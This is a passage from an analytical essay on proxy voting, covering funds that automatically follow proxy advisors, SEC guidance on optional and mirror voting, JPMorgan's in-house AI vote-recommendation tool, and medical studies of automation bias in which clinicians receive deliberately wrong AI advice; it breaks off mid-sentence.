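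Matsusaka and Shu's longer series for mutual fund families shows no sustained decline in robo-voting between 2013 and 2021. This is evidence against the 2019 guidance having a large effect, at least on the families that followed an advisor on everything. But robo-voting might have risen without the guidance, and the series doesn't capture partial robo-voting. The Glass Lewis submission records would be more informative, but the published data end in 2017, before any of these measures.

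Partial robo-voting may account for most unreviewed votes. Rose looked for it in the records of the State of Wisconsin Investment Board, a public pension investor with some voting rules of its own. The board agreed with ISS on 94% of "for" recommendations in 2020, so it isn't among the 114. But on 61 of 175 types of proposal since 2015, it had matched at least 99.5% of ISS's recommendations both for and against. On one type, restrictions on directors working for competitors, it voted with ISS all 275 times, including 29 votes against. State Street matched ISS this closely on only 33 of 253 types.

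The Wisconsin board told the SEC that it decides votes using its own guidelines and routinely opposes its advisor's policy. This could be true on disputed topics where the board has written rules, even if it leaves the rest to ISS. Rose's data also can't rule out that the board and ISS simply agree on the other topics.

Public pension funds could provide a better test of the SEC's guidance, because the SEC doesn't regulate them as investment advisers. If agreement on disputed votes fell among private managers after 2019 but not among similar pension funds, the guidance would be a plausible cause. Even then, the managers might only have written more custom rules, without reviewing the advice more closely. So far there is little evidence that the rules increased scrutiny, though the data are too poor to rule out a modest increase.

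### The case for banning auto-submission

The National Investor Relations Institute, which represents people who handle companies' dealings with shareholders, wanted to go much further than the SEC. According to Rose, it argued in 2018 that advisors should not be allowed to cast a client's votes by applying the client's general guidelines. This would stop automatic voting under custom policies as well as under the benchmark.

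The best argument for a ban is that many votes are cast before a company can respond to a recommendation against it. Placenti describes a survey of 100 companies by four law firms, in which 35 companies reported 93 recommendations against their position over two years. In 2017, when ISS opposed a company's position, an average of 19.3% of the total vote came in on ISS's side within three business days. All the companies said they would need at least three business days to respond effectively, and 68% said at least five.

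The survey was small and not random, and the companies had an interest in complaining. Some early votes may also have come from analysts who had already studied the proxy statement and were waiting only for the recommendation. But a fund that has voted is unlikely to notice a correction unless it has a way to check for one.

Corrections sometimes matter. Placenti reviewed companies' filings from 2016 to September 2018 and found 107 that alleged serious problems in an advisor's report, including 39 that alleged factual errors. These are the companies' own claims, and there are few of them compared with the thousands of meetings held each year. Placenti notes that companies may be legally liable for false statements in such filings, and suspects that many don't bother to file because investors have already voted.

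The main objection to a ban is that it would spread a fund's attention more thinly. Suppose a fund has 3,000 ballots a year and 600 hours of analysts' time. It lets the platform submit 2,700 ballots and spends two hours on each of the other 300. If a ban forces someone to spend five minutes on each routine ballot, that takes 225 hours and leaves 375 for the 300 important ballots, or 75 minutes each. The fund then reviews every ballot but may catch fewer of the important mistakes.

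This result depends on how the fund responds. If it hired more staff, the ban would produce some extra review at a cost to its investors. If the platform let it approve all 2,700 ballots at once, the ban would change almost nothing. The fund might also stop casting routine votes where its agreement with clients allows.

A narrower ban on automatic voting, applying only when a company has formally disputed the advice, looks more promising. At the rate Placenti found, it would affect about 40 filings a year, so it would take little of anyone's time. But companies would surely file more often if that stopped automatic votes against them. Managers facing an adverse recommendation could dispute it on weak grounds and hope that inattentive funds never voted. To prevent this, the SEC could limit the ban to disputes that allege factual errors, or have the platform submit the original votes at the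 deadline if nobody acts.

Neither side has tested its prediction. A voting platform could do so by choosing at random which clients must confirm their votes after a company disputes the advice. Researchers could then check whether those clients were more likely than the others to open the company's reply or change a vote, and whether they spent less time on other ballots. Cases where the advisor later admitted a factual error would be the most useful.

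### The executive order and ISS's client data

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14366, which directs the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Labor Department to act on proxy advisors. Trump complained that ISS and Glass Lewis push political agendas on diversity and the environment, according to Goodwin's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order*. The SEC's main task was to review its rules and guidance on proxy advisors and shareholder proposals, according to National Law Review's *Proxy Advisors in the Crosshairs* (2025). A year later the commission issued another supplement to its guidance. It repeated the 2019 duty to investigate but mostly discussed ways for managers to vote less.

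The order mainly concerns the content of the advice, while the 2019 guidance concerned what managers do with it. Slanted advice does more harm if clients approve it automatically, but making the advice more neutral wouldn't make anyone review it. Careful clients could reject slanted advice even without government intervention.

The SEC also began examining ISS in March 2026 and asked for data on its recommendations and votes. ISS did not hand over everything, and the commission issued a subpoena on July 21. On September 4, the SEC asked a federal court in Pennsylvania to enforce the subpoena. It said it had not concluded that anyone broke the law (SEC, 2026). The commission wants client-level voting data to examine whether political or policy aims drive ISS's advice to its clients' detriment, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Seeks Court Order for ISS Client Data Sought in ESG Probe*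 (2026).

ISS is contesting the SEC's demand for millions of lines of data on its clients' votes, as described in ISS STOXX's *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026). It has also raised concerns about political retaliation. At a hearing in the fall, the judge appeared reluctant to block the subpoena, according to Law360's *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'*. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

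If the data include custom recommendations, the SEC could see which clients never depart from them, which outside researchers have not been able to measure for ISS. It would still need the platform's submission records to learn whether anyone had acted on the ballots before they went out. The investigation might also change how clients vote. A manager worried that the government will examine its votes on political topics may review those votes more carefully, or simply adopt whatever policy seems least likely to attract attention.

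## Investors who are allowed not to vote

If pressure to vote makes managers approve recommendations they haven't read, managers under less pressure should skip the votes they don't care about and think harder about the ones they cast. Researchers can't test this on mutual funds, because practically all of them vote. But most hedge funds, private wealth managers, banks and pension funds are free to leave a ballot blank, and since 2023 a US rule has required them to disclose their votes on executive pay.

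Iliev and Lowry (2026), in *Optional Shareholder Voting*, studied these disclosures for 7,021 annual meetings between July 2023 and June 2025. They call the investors "institutional managers", which include every kind of large institution except mutual funds and similar registered funds. They assume that mutual funds must vote, citing an SEC statement from 2003. The SEC has since given the funds' managers more discretion over whether to vote, but every mutual fund in the data voted at least some of its shares.

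### Who votes when voting is optional

Only 44% of institutional managers reported voting on any pay plan. Another 33% had a stated policy of not voting, so they presumably wouldn't vote even in a fight for control of a company. A further 14% simply didn't vote. For the other 9%, a different manager reported the votes, so turnout may be a little above 44%.

| Type of institutional manager | Voted at least some holdings | Stated policy of not voting |
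|---|---|---|
| Activists | 81% | 2% |
| Other hedge funds | 73% | 9% |
| Private wealth managers | 29% | 64% |
| All others | 40% | 31% |

Larger managers voted more often, so institutional managers still cast votes on $22 trillion of shares in 2025, compared with $9 trillion for mutual funds. Turnout also rose with the size of the stake, from 42% for the smallest fifth of positions to 67% for the largest fifth.

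Iliev and Lowry explain this with a simple model in which a manager can not vote, cast a default vote for management, or pay for research. The net value of research is v × S × p − C, where S is the value of the stake, p is the chance that research finds a problem, v is the fraction by which opposing management then raises the company's value, and C is the cost of the research. Suppose p is 20%, v is 1% and C is $2,000. Research is then worthwhile only if the stake is above $1 million. With a smaller stake, the manager casts a default vote if its value exceeds the small effort of submitting it, and otherwise doesn't vote. A mutual fund has to vote, so it copies its proxy advisor.

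This model, unlike Hu, Malenko and Zytnick's formula, leaves out the chance that a vote changes nothing, so real managers probably have even less reason to do research than the model implies.

### Default votes without compulsion

Institutional managers don't seem to have taken special care with the votes they chose to cast on small positions. In the smallest fifth of positions, they supported management 5 percentage points more often than mutual funds did. The gap was 15 to 26 points on pay plans that ISS opposed or that won less than 80% support.

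Among private wealth managers that voted on at least ten pay plans, 63% sided with management at least 99% of the time. Every type of institutional manager was more likely to do so than mutual funds were. As with fund families, chance may explain such high agreement for some managers with few votes, but for hardly any with many.

The freedom not to vote probably removes some nominal approval, but plenty remains, and careless voters differ in whom they follow. Small institutional managers tend to back management, while small mutual funds are more likely to copy ISS, which at least passes on ISS's research into the pay plan.

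On the largest fifth of positions, institutional managers supported management 4 percentage points less often than mutual funds, and 6 to 8 points less often on contentious plans. Large institutional managers were also more critical than small ones, particularly at companies with long-serving chief executives, unusually high pay or a lot of spare cash, where governance problems are more common. This pattern looks more like real scrutiny than automatic approval.

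But a bigger stake doesn't seem to make a given manager more critical. Iliev and Lowry compared each manager's holdings and found slightly more support for company management where the stake was larger. Larger positions draw more critical votes overall because large, critical managers hold most of them. Iliev and Lowry suspect that managers stay friendly with the companies in which they hold the largest stakes so that they can press for changes in private.

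These investors were not randomly assigned to optional or compulsory voting, so other differences between them may explain the contrast. Mutual funds are more likely to subscribe to a proxy advisor. A private wealth manager might back management on everything even if the law required it to vote. Investors who dislike a company's board can also sell their shares, which leaves friendlier holders to vote, although Iliev and Lowry found only weak evidence of this. They could cleanly match only about two-thirds of the managers to their holdings.

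Comparing the same investors before and after a rule change would be a better test. If some index funds stop voting on routine items, researchers could check whether those funds depart from their advisor's recommendations more often on the items they still vote on.

### The SEC's alternatives to voting on everything

Such a change may be coming. In December 2026, the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* gave managers several ways to vote less. It deals mainly with passive strategies, such as index funds and funds that trade by formula. A manager and its client can agree that the manager will never vote, will only vote "abstain", or will vote only on certain matters, such as mergers and contested board elections.

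The guidance also covers two ways of passing the decision to others (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). Under mirror voting, a manager splits its votes in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders. Under pass-through voting, the fund's investors state their preferences or pick a policy from a menu, and the fund divides its votes accordingly. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said voting every share had become "almost an unwritten rule".

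The manager must disclose the arrangement fully and get the client's informed consent. For a mutual fund, however, the client is legally the fund itself, and its board can agree without asking the people whose savings are in the fund. The SEC also accepts that consent can sometimes be implicit. A client who signs a long contract without noticing the clause on voting has approved the arrangement without reviewing it, as a careless manager does with a ballot.

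### Absent, abstaining and mirrored shares

These options can produce different results even if nobody else changes their vote. Suppose index funds own 20 of a company's 100 shares, and the other holders cast 45 votes for a proposal and 35 against.

| What the index funds do | Support among votes for or against | Support among shares present | Support among all shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 56% | 56% | 45% |
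| Vote "abstain" | 56% | 45% | 45% |
| Mirror the others | 56% | 56% | 56% |

If the proposal needs a majority of the votes for or against, it passes whichever of the three options the index funds choose. If it needs a majority of the shares present, abstaining defeats it. If it needs a majority of all shares, it passes only if the index funds mirror the others. So none of the three options is neutral under every rule.

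Mirroring can also give a few voters control of the outcome. *Mirroring the Market* (2026), on the Harvard forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, 50 held by an index fund and 50 by active investors. If only one active investor votes, with a single share in favor, a fund that mirrors the vote adds its 50 shares. The proposal then has the support of 51% of all shares, although an investor with 1% made the decision.

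This seems to be rare at real companies. In *Mirror Voting*, Hu, Bishop and Partnoy (2026) recalculated the results of about 645,000 items voted on between 2005 and 2025. In the June version, only 12 results would have changed if index funds had mirrored everyone else's votes. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, 1,996 would have changed if the funds hadn't voted. Mirroring and not voting give the same result under a simple majority of votes cast, so most of the difference presumably comes from rules that also count other shares.

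The figure of 12 now looks too precise. In a revised abstract, Hu and colleagues describe a new method of counting votes and say that mirroring would have changed fewer than half a percent of results, and potentially far fewer. Half a percent of 645,000 is more than 3,000. Hu and colleagues still find mirroring the least disruptive of the rules they compared.

They also lowered their estimate of how many meetings would have lacked a quorum, the minimum number of shares that must be present to do business, without index funds. The estimate was one meeting in ten in June and about 3% in the September version, which the SEC cites. That may be too low for what the SEC now allows, because funds that trade by formula could stay away too. But a manager can easily avoid the problem by voting "abstain" or by voting on a single item, since a share voted on any item counts as present for the whole meeting.

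### Fund investors who choose a policy

Pass-through voting gives the decision to people who may care more about it than the manager does. Vanguard began its program, Investor Choice, in 2023. By July 2026 it had 507,000 participants with $151.3 billion in eligible funds, up from 82,000 with about $9 billion a year earlier.

Most of that growth probably came from opening the program to more funds. The $9 billion was about 3.4% of the $264 billion then eligible, according to Vanguard (2025). Vanguard (2026) puts eligible assets at roughly $4 trillion, so the latest share is about 3.8%. In a survey of 914 investors that Vanguard commissioned, 55% expressed strong interest in such programs, though far fewer seem to take part.

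Almazora reports that, weighted by assets, 38% of participants' selections went to a policy of voting with company boards, 28% to the funds' own policy, and only 1% to mirror voting. Younger investors chose the ESG policy at about twice the rate of older ones, and women chose ESG policies more often than men (Segal, 2026, *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate*).

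In 2025, Vanguard's participants directed votes on thousands of ballot items by picking one of five options. The votes followed automatically from that choice, as they do with Glass Lewis's ready-made policies.

Letting investors choose how to vote may produce votes that fit their values better, but those votes no longer draw on what the manager knows about the company. Malenko and Malenko, who also modelled how buying advice crowds out research, analyze this trade-off in *Voting Choice* (2023). If investors mainly disagree about goals, letting them choose can help. If they share a goal and the manager is better informed, delegating the vote to the manager may serve them better.

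Brav, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution*, estimated that sixteen close votes would have gone the other way if Vanguard's program had covered all its indexed assets in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, two proposals from dissident shareholders would have failed because many participants had chosen to follow the board. In 2025, the wider program would have helped activists whom Vanguard opposed. The estimate depends on participants resembling the many investors who never chose a policy, which seems doubtful.

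Brav and colleagues also worry that these programs could shift voting power to proxy advisors, which design many of the policies on the menus. An investor who wanted to take power away from a large fund manager could end up giving it to ISS or Glass Lewis.

### Standing instructions to vote with the board

Individual shareholders vote about 30% of the time, compared with 77% for institutions. To get more votes from individuals, some companies now let them sign up once to have all their shares voted as the board recommends at every later meeting. SEC staff cleared the first such program, at ExxonMobil, in September 2025. A year later they cleared programs at Goldman Sachs and Tesla and let any company copy Tesla's (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*).

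This is automatic approval, but the shareholder chooses it openly. Toews, which the SEC penalized over a similar instruction, was voting its clients' shares. Individuals voting their own shares have no duty to anyone else to review the votes. Goldman's shareholders can also override the instruction on a particular item or leave the program.

*Standing Voting Instructions* (Fisch 2017) makes the best case for letting individuals vote this way. Institutions can already automate their votes, while individuals have to submit new instructions for every meeting. Some rules also count unvoted shares as votes against a proposal, so a company may be unable to repeal an outdated charter clause even if nearly everyone who votes supports the repeal.

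Her argument supports giving investors a choice of instructions, but companies don't have to offer one. The SEC staff said in October 2026 that companies need not provide an instruction to vote against the board. James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, called the approved design "blatantly one-sided". Hunter reports that McRitchie would prefer instructions based on investors' own priorities, such as limits on executive pay.

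The one-sided version could decide a close vote. In a hypothetical company, individuals own 30% of the shares and institutions own 70%, with the turnout rates above. If institutions vote 60% against a pay plan and individuals vote 80% for it, the plan loses with 46% support. If a third of the shares that individuals left unvoted instead automatically follow the board's recommendation to approve the plan, it passes with 51%.

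In the June version of Hu and colleagues' study, 1,439 past results would have changed if individuals' shares had been voted with management by default. Real programs would change fewer because shareholders have to enroll. Hardly any companies used such programs in 2026, but Tesla's lets shareholders enroll between meetings, so 2027 could be different.

### Unsigned decisions and the votes that remain

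When a fund votes without reviewing the proposal, its vote adds to a total that boards and courts treat as the shareholders' judgment, whereas a blank ballot can't be mistaken for a review. Fisch notes that Delaware law largely shields a board's decision from judges once an informed shareholder vote has approved it. That protection depends on what the company disclosed, not on whether shareholders read it, so a fund that never opened the disclosure still helps the board qualify for it.

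Not voting therefore seems more honest than approving a vote in name only, provided the manager discloses it. The form that institutional managers file makes this fairly clear, because they must state whether they have a policy of not voting or just didn't vote. Mirror voting makes it hard to see. In the 100-share example, the tally shows 100 votes, although the holders of only 80 shares decided how to vote. Standing instructions have the same problem, but companies could solve it by publishing how many votes were cast under such instructions.

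Honest withdrawal from voting can still make a company's decisions worse, because careful managers may withdraw too. The remaining votes should be better informed on average if only careless managers stop voting, but the SEC's guidance doesn't distinguish careless managers from careful ones. A manager might stop voting because it never read the ballots, or because it read them closely and got tired of political criticism.

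If the three largest index managers gave up their quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies, an activist with 8% of the votes would have almost 11%. Funds that copy ISS and individuals with standing instructions to back the board would gain in the same proportion. Mirroring has the same effect, because the index funds split their votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders.

Supporters of mirroring see this as its purpose. Macey (2026) argues in *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets* that index funds erode corporate accountability. Other shareholders may well have more reason to study a particular company, but a larger share of the vote is also more useful to someone with a private agenda. Lund and Talley (2026) argue in *House of Mirrors* that mirror voting can change how the remaining voters behave. The recalculated votes can't reflect such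 a change because they keep everyone else's votes the same.

Voting only on mergers and contested board elections looks better than not voting at all, because a manager could spend its time on the votes where a mistake would do the most harm. But the manager would still give up most votes on executive pay, including those at companies where the institutional managers in Iliev and Lowry's data were most critical. Management would then face less opposition from large shareholders who had read the pay plan, as well as fewer automatic votes against it from funds that hadn't.

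## JPMorgan's use of AI to recommend votes

In 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business stopped relying on proxy advisors for its votes at US companies and began doing the research itself. The business oversees $4.3 trillion, including about $1.3 trillion in equities. Its AI tool, Proxy IQ, analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. JPMorgan has published little about how its staff use the results.

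### What JPMorgan has said

Press reports made the switch public in early January 2026. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* describes a company memo about plans for Proxy IQ to cover the whole US voting process and replace outside data collection and voting recommendations. JPMorgan declined to comment on the Wall Street Journal's report, according to Mondaq's *JPMorgan's Split With Proxy Advisers A Harbinger For The 2026 Proxy Season*.

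In April, J.P. Morgan Asset Management described using AI to "assess filings, aggregate data and summarize research" in its *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). Erdoes (2026), who heads JPMorgan's wider asset and wealth management division, described in *Letter to Shareholders* a "stewardship workflow" that combines this data with the views of the firm's investors. Since April 1, the asset manager has used no proxy advisor's research or data on US companies, except where a conflict of interest or a legal requirement leads it to delegate a vote.

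Neither description mentions the AI recommending how to vote. That detail comes from the Journal, which reported that Proxy IQ was to give recommendations to portfolio managers, according to the summary in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* by Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues. The distinction matters because a person can accept a recommendation without reading it, but would still have to choose a vote if given only a summary. The Journal is probably right, since the memo presented the tool as a replacement for outside recommendations. But it is unclear whether Proxy IQ recommends a vote on every item or only some.

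JPMorgan already controlled these votes before it used Proxy IQ, and there is no sign that it sells the tool's advice to other investors, as ISS does with its own. The Fortune opinion piece *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) went further than the evidence when it suggested that JPMorgan "may be quietly installing itself" as a new gatekeeper.

Torrenzano also wrote that JPMorgan would rely solely on Proxy IQ. But under the firm's voting policy, outside voting services still process its votes, and they decide how to vote for some index strategies and in some cases where the bank has a conflict of interest.

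### Who makes the final decision

J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) leave the final decision on most votes with people, though not always with portfolio managers. A "proxy administrator" in each region oversees the voting with stewardship specialists and the investment teams. A written rule sets the vote on many items. Staff can depart from the rule, but the administrator must review their reasons and keep a record.

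Other items, such as executive pay and contested elections, have no fixed answer. The administrator either sends them to portfolio managers or decides them based on the firm's experience with similar votes.

AI could have a large effect at this step. If the AI's summary of a pay plan leaves out an unusual severance clause, the administrator might treat the plan as routine, and no portfolio manager would look at it. JPMorgan doesn't seem to have disclosed whether Proxy IQ helps decide which items portfolio managers see.

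The records of departures from the rules also wouldn't show how often staff reject the AI's output. If Proxy IQ misapplied a rule and somebody corrected it, the final vote would follow the rule, so there would be no departure to record.

### The approver's position before and after

JPMorgan stopped showing its staff proxy advisors' recommendations a year before it dropped their US research.

| Voting season | Proxy advisors' recommendations shown to staff | Research on US companies |
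|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | In-house and outside |
| 2025 | No | In-house and outside |
| 2026 | No | In-house only, using AI |

In 2024, JPMorgan staff had recommendations from ISS or Glass Lewis. If the Journal is right about Proxy IQ, staff who voted without an outside recommendation in 2025 had recommendations again in 2026, this time from AI. The tool may have given them a default just after they had learned to vote without one.

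The workload has probably changed little. In 2025 the firm voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings worldwide. It ended that year with 31 stewardship specialists, seven more than a year earlier. If each works 1,800 hours a year and spends half of that on voting, they have about 17 minutes per proposal. That is generous for the industry, and portfolio managers help with the harder votes. But most votes are due in the spring, when staff have much less time per proposal.

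Outsiders are now less able to catch mistakes in the recommendations. A company that thinks ISS has misread its pay plan can dispute the report publicly, as companies did in many of the filings that Placenti counted. If Proxy IQ makes a similar mistake, the company will probably never know, and no other client sees the same report, so JPMorgan's own staff are the only people likely to notice.

Owning the tool that recommends votes also makes independence a problem. JPMorgan's bank may be advising a company on how to defend itself against an activist while its asset managers vote on the activist's nominees. In such cases the policy allows the firm to let an independent voting service decide, because a tool owned by the bank could hardly resolve the bank's own conflict of interest.

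### A test of AI as a proxy advisor

Nobody outside JPMorgan has tested Proxy IQ, but two finance professors, Matthew Souther and Choonsik Lee, have tested a different AI model as a proxy advisor. They describe the study in a 2026 article for ECGI, the European governance research network. They wanted a benchmark to check whether ISS follows its published guidelines, because ISS also sells consulting to companies whose proposals it evaluates.

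For each of more than 5,000 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021, Souther and Lee gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct the relevant ISS guideline, the sponsor's supporting statement and management's opposing statement. The model had to answer "for" or "against". They set it up to give the same answer whenever it received the same input, so that other researchers could repeat the test.

The model agreed with ISS about 74% of the time. This rate is hard to judge because the article doesn't report how often ISS supported the proposals. If ISS had supported 65% of them, a model that always answered "for" would have agreed with it 65% of the time.

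Agreement was higher where the guideline was explicit and lower where it called for judgment. ISS's guidelines also became much less explicit. Fewer than 15% of those that applied to these proposals were "case-by-case" in 2010, compared with nearly 45% in 2021. For 2026, ISS moved shareholder proposals on climate, diversity, human rights and political contributions to case-by-case review, according to Braswell and colleagues. When the model and ISS disagree, less explicit guidelines make it harder to tell whether either has made a mistake.

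Souther and Lee also found that when a company had hired a governance consultant, the model was more likely to support a shareholder proposal that ISS opposed. This could mean that consultants get companies more lenient treatment from ISS. But a consultant might have helped the company fix the problem or explain its practices to ISS, and the model's only inputs were the guideline and the two statements. Souther and Lee don't claim that consultants buy favorable recommendations, and they present the model as a check on proxy advisors, not a replacement.

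### Predicting votes and recommending well

After accounting for ISS's recommendation, Souther and Lee found that the model's recommendations still helped predict how much support a proposal would get. They describe the model as more predictive than a positive ISS recommendation alone.

That doesn't show its advice was good. Suppose shareholders vote on 1,000 management proposals and reject 20. A fund that studied all of them would oppose those 20 and 30 others that passed. A model that predicted every result correctly would miss 30 of the 50 proposals the fund should oppose. A model that matched the fund's votes would give better advice, even though it would predict only 97% of the results correctly.

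High accuracy is also easy to achieve on management's proposals. Stewart (2026) reports in *US Proxy-Voting Trends* that their average support was 95.6% in 2025, so a program that always answered "for" would match nearly all the votes. Votes on shareholder proposals are harder to predict, but they still include votes by funds that copied an advisor or followed management out of habit.

People sometimes judge human voters in the same way. *The Accountability Gap* (Gaster, Falada and Weaver, 2026), written for an investor advocacy group, examined 27 executive pay proposals that shareholders rejected in 2026. Vanguard had supported 17 of the 25 it voted on, and Goldman Sachs 19 of 24. These votes may well have been mistakes, but being in the minority doesn't prove it, since Vanguard or Goldman might have studied the plans and liked them.

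Souther and Lee have somewhat better evidence that the model's recommendations reflected something real about the companies, because they compare the recommendations with events instead of other people's votes. The model's recommendations on environmental and social proposals predicted later incidents at the companies, while ISS's did not. This doesn't show that passing the proposals would have prevented the incidents.

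Hindsight may also have helped the model. Meta released it in December 2024, years after the last votes in the sample, so its training text could have included news about both the votes and the incidents. Testing a model on votes held after its release would avoid this problem. Such a test could also use a current model, which might apply the guidelines much better than Llama-3.3 did.

### Cheaper research on every item

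In his January 2026 speech, Daly of the SEC also promoted AI to managers. He described an AI agent that could read hundreds of proxy statements, compare them with a manager's stated values and recommend votes, "pretty much, for free". He said people need to review the output, and managers should consider transparency, auditability and their duty to clients. He was speaking for himself, not for the commission.

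Cheaper research could make many more votes worth reviewing. In the earlier example based on Hu, Malenko and Zytnick's formula, a $50 review of a toss-up paid off only for a fund with a stake of at least $5 million. At $100 an hour, $50 buys half an hour of an analyst's time. If an AI summary cut the review to five minutes, it would pay off at a stake of about $830,000. This assumes that five minutes with the summary is as likely to reveal a problem as half an hour with the proxy statement, but an analyst won't find the severance clause in a summary that omits it.

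In-house AI might improve voting even if nobody reviewed its recommendations. In the earlier example, eleven equal shareholders all follow one advisor, so the majority is right 80% of the time, as often as the advisor. If each shareholder follows its own AI, also right 80% of the time, and the AIs' mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 99% of the time. Real AI tools would probably share more mistakes, because many managers would build on the same few models and give them the same filings. Still, this seems a good argument for many in-house tools over one dominant advisor.

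### A new default to follow

The argument against expecting more scrutiny is that AI changes the source of the default but not the approver's incentives. In the same speech, Daly said of proxy advisors' recommendations that "we all know how much effort it takes" to override a default, and overriding an AI agent's default still takes effort.

Staff may even question an in-house tool less than they questioned ISS, because it applies the firm's own policy, which gives them more reason to trust it. The firm has also promoted the tool to its shareholders, which might make an analyst less willing to report repeated errors on pay plans. But an analyst who can talk to the engineers might report more errors than one dealing with a vendor.

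Automatic approval would also become harder to detect. Daly suggested that clients should worry if a manager's votes on non-routine matters are nearly identical to a proxy advisor's standard positions. Researchers can check for this when they have the advisor's recommendations, but a manager that approved everything its own AI recommended would look independent in the studies that count robo-voters.

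Other large managers have mostly changed who votes rather than who makes the recommendations. BlackRock has split its stewardship staff into two teams, one for its active funds, and Vanguard lets fund investors choose a voting policy. Braswell and colleagues expect more investors to develop their own AI for voting and think companies may use AI to predict the results.

### Figures that would settle the matter

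JPMorgan does not appear to have published how often its staff depart from Proxy IQ. The voting totals in its latest stewardship report are for 2025, before the full switch. JPMorgan opposed management on about 10.5% of proposals that year.

The spring 2026 votes of JPMorgan's funds should be in their Form N-PX filings, which were due by the end of August. But those filings don't show whether the votes followed the AI's recommendations. Atlantic Union Bankshares' *Form N-PX Proxy Voting Record* (2026), for example, lists how the bank voted and whether it sided with management, but not what anyone had recommended.

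Even an overall rate of agreement with Proxy IQ would be of little use, because a tool that always recommended voting with management would have matched 89.5% of JPMorgan's votes in 2025. More useful figures would be how often staff changed a recommendation on executive pay and other case-by-case items, and how many of those items reached a portfolio manager.

The most useful figure would be the share of wrong recommendations that staff caught. Suppose people who hadn't seen the AI's answers reviewed 1,000 of its recommendations and found 40 that were wrong by JPMorgan's own standards. If staff had corrected 30 of them before the vote, that would be good evidence of scrutiny. If they had corrected only two, most of the approval was probably nominal. If staff changed nothing else, they would have agreed with the AI on 97% of items in the first case and 99.8% in the second.

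Outsiders could learn a little from votes on which JPMorgan's teams disagreed. There were 2,198 of these in 2025, including 1,769 in the Americas. Staff may still read outside research on companies outside the US, so votes at those companies are a rough comparison group. If split votes fell sharply at US companies in 2026 but not elsewhere, portfolio managers may have started to rely on a common recommendation. A change in the mix of proposals could also cause such a drop.

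JPMorgan could get a clearer answer by planting a few wrong recommendations, counting how many its staff reject, and correcting the rest before the votes go out.

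## Medical experiments with deliberately wrong machine advice

Voting records can't show how many wrong recommendations a fund catches, because nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. Medical researchers can measure this by using cases with a known diagnosis. They replace some of the machine's correct recommendations with wrong ones and measure the doctors' catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations the doctors reject.

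These experiments measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from research on aircraft cockpits. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) recounts two kinds of mistake that Mosier and colleagues described in 1997. In a commission error, a person abandons a correct judgment because of a wrong automated cue. In an omission error, the person misses something that the automation failed to flag. A fund that overlooks a bad pay plan because ISS raised no objection makes an omission error.

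### Doctors' accuracy with wrong advice

A randomized trial in Pakistan tested 44 doctors between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

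According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given flawed ones. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

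The 76.1% includes three cases per doctor with sound advice. If the doctors were right in 90.5% of those, like the other group, they were right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, since the two figures average about 76%. So the wrong advice probably misled them less than half the time. But only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and a doctor who never opened a recommendation didn't catch its error.

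The trial also had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. For example, if doctors working alone would have got 75% of the three altered cases right, wrong advice would have lowered accuracy on those cases by 13 points, and good advice would have raised it by the other 15 points of the 28-point gap.

Experiments on mammograms do include unaided reading. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, first alone, then with AI ratings, and finally with AI ratings and heatmaps of the areas that influenced the AI. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for mammograms. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead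 radiologists* reports that, without heatmaps, the altered ratings misled them in about a third of cases.

An AI tool's missed cancers may be a bigger danger than its false alarms. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from the British breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers picked cases in which a commercial AI tool had made real mistakes, rather than planting errors. The readers examined these cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with the tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the median reader found 71% unaided but 39% with the tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On the 14 healthy cases with false alarms, readers did better with the tool, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%.

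Eye-tracking suggests that the readers were still examining the images. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it, and each fixation was about 4% shorter with the tool. These changes are small compared with the drop from 71% to 39%. The tool's failure to mark the cancers seems to have affected how readers judged the images more than how hard they looked. If so, the tool influenced readers who were still reviewing the images, and a record of their viewing activity would not have revealed the problem.

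### Experience as protection

An older experiment found even more deference. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, then wrong for 12 of the other 40. The radiologists gave these percentages of correct ratings:

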